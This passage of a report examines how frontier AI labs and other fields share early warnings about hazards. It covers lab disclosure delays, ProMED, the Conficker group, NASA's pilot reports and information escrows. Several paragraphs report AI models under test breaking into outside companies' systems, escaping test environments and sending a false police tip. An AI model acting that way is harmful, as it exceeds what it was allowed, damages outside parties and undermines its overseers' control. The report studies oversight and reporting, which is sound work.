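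Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares it to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It might not collect reports of dangerous capabilities.

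Anthropic carried out a private version of the last two steps with Mythos. The company was both finder and coordinator, and it chose the defenders itself, including its rival Google.

### How quickly labs reported the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models under test at several labs reached real systems outside the tests. Although these were incidents rather than milestones, they show how fast labs disclose bad news. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). British government testers reported a separate case. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* appeared in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

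Anthropic made its four disclosures over 41 days. During that time, a rival that relied on the first one would have had incomplete information.

The delay is clearest in a smaller case. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic reported publicly on such cases on 9 October, 70 to 100 days after the tip, depending on which day in July it was sent. The police had marked the tip as spam, so a victim outside the lab doesn't guarantee a quick alarm either.

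A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped much if most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the incident. Suppose a lab takes 60 days to discover an incident. It would then have to report it within 75 days of the event under California's deadline, or within 63 under New York's. Better monitoring that found the incident in 10 days would save 50 days, far more than any shorter deadline could.

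The American laws might not have applied anyway. California counts an event as an incident only if it causes certain kinds of harm or involves a model deceiving its developer, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The EU's definition fits the break-ins better because it includes cyberattacks, though it is less clear how it applies to a model that isn't yet on the market. Much of what the public learned last summer probably came out only because labs chose to publish it.

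No public record seems to show anyone at a rival lab hearing about these incidents from a friend before the official disclosure, though it may have happened. "Check your sandboxes" is the easiest kind of warning to give, yet several labs had the same kind of problem within a few months. Either such tips were rare, they came too late, or the people who heard them couldn't get their own labs to act.

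### The two kinds of channel compared

There is little evidence on either side. The middle columns of the table list recorded facts, and the last column gives a judgement based on them.

| Criterion | Informal channels: recorded facts | Formal channels: recorded facts | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Rumours reached OpenAI about a rival's chatbot in 2022 and a mathematical result in 2026. No public case shows a friend's tip revealing a dangerous capability milestone to a rival. | OpenAI published the Astra finding. The Forum gives no count of warnings about capabilities. | Unknown for both. Formal channels are probably better when a lab wants to report, and informal ones may be the only hope when it doesn't. |
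| False alarm rate | In the press, 33% of merger rumours came true within a year. Nobody has measured the rate for AI labs. | No published count. | Probably lower for formal channels, because a lab usually checks a result before reporting it. |
| Lead time | The rumour about the Euler proof took 17 days to reach OpenAI. | OpenAI published the Astra finding after 1 day. Legal deadlines run from 24 hours to 15 days for incidents, and are normally three months for summaries about internal use. | A friend could be faster while testing is still under way. After that, a willing lab is faster. |
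| Accuracy of content | The same rumour named the wrong problem and exaggerated the result. | State incident reports must give a date and a plain description. Labs may redact what they publish. | Better for formal channels, though redactions can remove what a rival most needs to know. |
| Response | OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a competing proof, and reportedly hurried out ChatGPT. | The Forum allows only safety and security uses, and reports improvements at member labs. | Confidential reports to a government are the least likely to start a race, but they help only if officials can act on them. |

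## Have other fields made informal warning networks work?

Doctors, computer security researchers and pilots often notice a danger before any official reports it. Their fields have tried to make personal warnings more reliable by adding a little structure, such as an editor to check them or a neutral office to receive them.

### Disease outbreaks

ProMED is an email list for news of disease outbreaks. *ProMED-mail* (Woodall and Calisher, 2001) describes the list's growth from 40 subscribers in 1994 to more than 20,000 in over 160 countries. Any subscriber can send in a report, and specialist moderators decide whether to publish it.

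On 10 February 2003, ProMED published a question from Stephen Cunnion, a retired US Navy doctor. A friend of his, a schoolteacher in California, had heard from someone in a teachers' chat room that hospitals in the Chinese city of Guangzhou had closed and people were dying. Cunnion asked whether anyone knew more. The next day Chinese officials reported 305 cases of an unexplained pneumonia and five deaths. The disease was SARS, which had already been spreading since November. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert 30 days after ProMED published Cunnion's question.

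ProMED's warning about Covid-19 also began with a private message. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health authority sent hospitals an urgent notice about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notice soon appeared on Chinese social media. At about 8:30 that evening in New York, a regular contributor emailed Marjorie Pollack, ProMED's deputy editor, about it, according to *How ProMED Crowdsourced the Arrival of Covid-19 and SARS*. Pollack said that she and others spent the next hour and a half looking for "a second, independent source" (ProMED, 2023).

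ProMED found a Chinese news report whose author had phoned Wuhan's health hotline and learned that the notice was genuine. The reporter hadn't seen any patients, but had traced the rumour to its origin, which was enough for ProMED to publish. *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) went out just before midnight, about three hours after the email. In it, ProMED reported 27 cases, seven of them severe, and asked which diseases doctors had ruled out, without naming the contributor. ProMED labelled both this post and its 2003 post as requests for information, so it could publish quickly without claiming to know what was happening.

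The WHO's office in China learned of the cases on 31 December, so ProMED's post gave at most a few hours of extra warning. The post also didn't cover whether the disease spread between people. China didn't confirm that it did until 20 January.

About 19 hours before ProMED's post, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told his former medical school classmates in a private chat group that seven people from a seafood market had SARS. He then added that doctors were still identifying the exact coronavirus. He asked the others to warn their families but not to pass the message on. Someone shared screenshots anyway. On 3 January, police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false rumours. He died of Covid-19 in February, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand in March.

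Li misidentified the disease but was right that it was dangerous. His classmates had the training to understand his message, as researchers at a rival AI lab would, but he had no protection once the message spread outside the group. ProMED's contributor took much less risk by passing on a notice that was already public.

### How fast and how accurate is ProMED?

*Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* (Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues, 2020) examined 371 events that ProMED had reported as undiagnosed disease in people between 2007 and 2018. Only 24 of them (6.5%) also appeared in the WHO's public outbreak news. ProMED reported 19 of those first, the WHO reported four first, and they tied on one.

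The study gives ProMED's median lead over the WHO as 18.5 days, but the individual leads it lists have a median of only nine. The higher figure seems to come from dropping the minus signs, which counts the four outbreaks where the WHO was first as if ProMED had been ahead. Nine days' warning about an AI model would still be useful.

The number of false alarms is harder to estimate. Doctors eventually diagnosed 34% of the events, but many of the others were probably real illnesses in places without good laboratories. If only outbreaks that reached the WHO's news count as important, about 14 of every 15 reports were unimportant. ProMED's readers can tolerate so many unimportant reports because reading a post and asking a question take little effort.

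Experts reported only 8% of the events, and the press reported the rest. ProMED therefore mostly finds and checks news that is already published. It would find much less if the information were a test score on a lab's internal page.

### Rival companies and the Conficker worm

Computer security specialists use private mailing lists to share news of attacks, and people usually need to know a member to join. In November 2008 the specialists began tracking Conficker, a program that spread by itself to millions of computers. Each infected computer checked a different set of 250 web addresses every day for new instructions. Researchers who took the program apart could predict the addresses and register them before its author did.

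The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the group that worked to contain the Conficker worm. The group started a mailing list on 28 January 2009, when nearly everyone on it knew one another. Some members worked for competing antivirus companies, so the group kept its data at Georgia Tech, a university all of them could treat as neutral. By 12 February, the group had registered every address the worm would use for the next ten days.

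A new version then appeared that would use 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. To deal with it, the group had to admit many strangers. By late March the list had at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was among them. The members split into smaller groups and blocked all the addresses on 1 April.

In March, volunteers also missed a few addresses, which let some infected computers upgrade to the new version. Many volunteers had full-time jobs and became exhausted. Relying on friends had also left out people who could have helped, such as one researcher who joined over a month late and said that "nobody invited us".

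Nearly all the members interviewed thought the group had stopped the worm's author from using it for a major attack, but they were judging their own work, and nobody knows whether the author planned one. At least five million computers stayed infected, and nobody identified the author. Microsoft called the result "a partial win for the bad guys", but used the group as a model for later operations that shut down other networks of infected computers.

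Several members had alerted friends at the FBI and other agencies, each without telling the rest of the group. The Rendon Group recommends an official route instead, because relying on social networks to alert the US government was "not sufficient or prudent". That advice is persuasive because it comes from people whose social network had worked unusually well.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017, Google researchers told chip makers about flaws that could let one program read another's private data. The companies agreed to keep the flaws, later called Meltdown and Spectre, secret until 9 January 2018 while they wrote fixes.

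The secret lasted about seven months, even though many companies had to know. But Linux is an operating system with public source code, so its developers had to make some of their changes in the open. Willison (2018) quotes an outsider who thought one change had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure". bit-tech's *Intel confirms Meltdown while Spectre hits everyone* (2018) traces the early news to people who analysed these changes. Google published the details on 3 January, six days early, according to Flashpoint.

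The outsiders' correct guess left defenders with six fewer days to prepare. Many developers were still testing their fixes, an engineer told All About Circuits. Some antivirus programs blocked the fixes, and people argued about which companies' chips had the flaws.

Something similar could reveal a secret AI model. If a lab used a powerful model to find flaws and reported them privately, software makers would publish an unusual number of fixes. An outsider might then guess that somebody had a model like Mythos, but would not know which lab. This works only when a lab helps fix the flaws. A model that can design a pathogen might leave no such trace.

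### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Connell (2017), who directed NASA's reporting system, adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also knew about the United incident.

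The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's system opened in April 1976.

Anyone can send NASA a report. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard explains that an analyst reads each report and may phone the sender with questions. NASA then removes the names of people and companies and returns the part of the form that identifies the sender. The order matters because an analyst can't ask an anonymous sender how they know something. Even so, NASA doesn't independently verify the reports.

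Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. Under "use immunity", the FAA can't use the report as evidence against the sender. Under "transactional immunity", it also waives the penalty if it learns of the mistake in some other way. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for the waiver:

- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
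- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reynard thinks such a system could start without the second kind of immunity, but not without the first. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. Pilots and others have sent more than 2.3 million reports, which have led to over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

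Even a good reporting system doesn't ensure that anyone acts. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. These reports went to a programme run with the airlines, but NASA's separate system had received similar ones.

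Some of the airport's controllers had also formed an informal working group. After a near miss in 2013 in the same area as the later crash, they proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. Managers above them didn't adopt the idea and didn't explain why. The controllers then asked the FAA to mark danger spots on pilots' maps. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground. The controllers' warnings were accurate and came years before the crash, but they couldn't change the route themselves.

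One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners. Nobody had routinely told operators about these events. A warning may do more good if it also reaches someone who can fix the hazard without asking permission.

### Scientists from rival countries

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 so that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss nuclear weapons in private. They attended as individuals, although Soviet scientists needed their government's approval. In 1962, Soviet and American participants proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could reveal secret underground nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy. But the test ban treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, so enforcing it didn't require the detectors.

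Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. Its participants probably helped officials understand what each side could accept, though historians disagree about how much they influenced treaties. Pugwash was much less useful for exposing secrets, as Matthew Meselson found when he tried to visit Sverdlovsk through a Pugwash contact.

Western and Chinese AI scientists have held similar meetings since 2023, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Such agreements could make a later warning easier to understand, because both sides would already have discussed what counts as dangerous. The meetings also create personal ties where few exist. But many participants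 are university professors who wouldn't see a lab's secret test results, and a lab employee who revealed such results at a meeting would face the same penalties as for revealing them anywhere else.

### Reports that wait for a match

An employee who knows about a dangerous model may stay silent because they don't want to be the first to speak. To address this problem, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose in *Information Escrows* that a person give a sealed report to a trusted agent, who forwards it only under conditions set in advance. For example, a victim of sexual harassment could ask the agent to send a complaint to the authorities only if someone else accuses the same person. They suggest that such escrows could also help whistleblowers.

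Suppose a neutral office ran an escrow for employees of three AI labs.

| Day | Who files | What they report | What the office does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tester at Lab A | A new model can break into well-defended systems | Holds the report |
| 4 | An engineer at Lab B | A model escaped from a common type of test environment | Holds the report |
| 9 | Another tester at Lab A | The same finding as the first tester | Sends both of Lab A's reports to a government agency |
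| 12 | An engineer at Lab C | An escape from the same type of test environment | Tells all three labs to check that type, without naming Labs B and C |

The match for the first tester's warning came eight days later. If OpenAI had made the finding about Astra, the same delay would have left 20 of the 28 days before release.

The escrow makes a warning more likely only if it makes people much more willing to report. Suppose eight people at Lab A know about the model, and each has a 5% chance of going to the authorities alone. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Now suppose that each has a 25% chance of filing with the escrow, and that nobody still speaks out alone. The chance of at least two reports is

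1 − 0.75⁸ − 8 × 0.25 × 0.75⁷ = 63%

But if each person had only a 10% chance of filing, the chance of a match would be 19%, which is worse than having no escrow. With eight people, the escrow helps only if each is at least about three times as likely to file as to speak out alone.

Waiting for a match also reduces false alarms. Suppose the lab hasn't reached a milestone, but each of eight employees has a 2% chance of wrongly thinking it has and filing a report. The chance of at least one mistaken report is about 15%, but the chance of at least two is about 1%. With the 5% prior from the earlier examples, a match would raise the probability of a milestone to 76%, compared with 24% if the office forwarded every report. These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, and two testers who misread the same chart would still produce a false match.

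Compartmentalisation weakens the escrow, because a match is unlikely when very few people know. If only three people know and each has a 25% chance of filing, the chance of at least two reports is about 16%. An employee who files with a private escrow may also break a confidentiality agreement, even if nobody ever opens the report. An escrow run by California's attorney general might avoid this problem for the testers whom SB 53 protects.

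### What AI labs could copy

Disease, computer worms and near misses in the air usually leave evidence that many people can see. A patient's family and nurses can see the illness, and security companies caught copies of Conficker on their own computers. With so many witnesses, somebody will probably speak up, but only a few people may know an AI lab's test result.

Members of these networks also seldom gain from hiding the danger. Antivirus companies competed, but none of them had made the worm, and no airline benefits when another airline's plane hits a mountain. Wuhan is a partial exception, because local officials had reasons to keep the outbreak quiet. Word still got out, partly because hospitals needed instructions. A lab that keeps a dangerous model to itself has few people to instruct, and it may protect its lead by staying silent.

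Some features of other fields' warning networks would work for hazards that several AI labs share, such as a weak type of test environment, but not for one lab's secret milestone.

| Feature | A hazard that several labs share | One lab's secret milestone |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral office receives reports | Useful | Useful, if employees may legally report to it |
| A specialist questions the sender before removing names | Useful | Useful |
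| The office publishes early and labels the news as unconfirmed | Useful | Risky, because rivals may speed up |
| The office removes the names of people and companies | Useful | Weak, because the warning has to identify the lab and few people could have sent it |
| A second source confirms the report | Often possible, because other labs can run the same test | Difficult, because outsiders can't test the model |
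| An escrow matches reports from different labs | Useful | Useless if only one lab has reached the milestone |
| The regulator waives penalties | Helps if the hazard involves a violation | Helps little, because the employer imposes most penalties |

AI labs differ seriously from aviation in who can punish the person reporting. The FAA was the agency pilots feared, so it could itself promise not to punish them. An AI lab's employee mostly fears being fired or sued by the lab, so the lab would have to promise not to retaliate, or a law would have to forbid it. A lab would probably make that promise more readily for warnings about shared hazards than for disclosures about its own lead over other labs.

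An office that handled only secret milestones would get very little practice. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, so its staff use the system constantly and pilots can see that it protects people. AI labs could encourage employees to send the office ordinary tips too, such as those about test environments and monitoring failures. An employee who sometimes contacted it about small problems would then attract less attention when reporting a large one.
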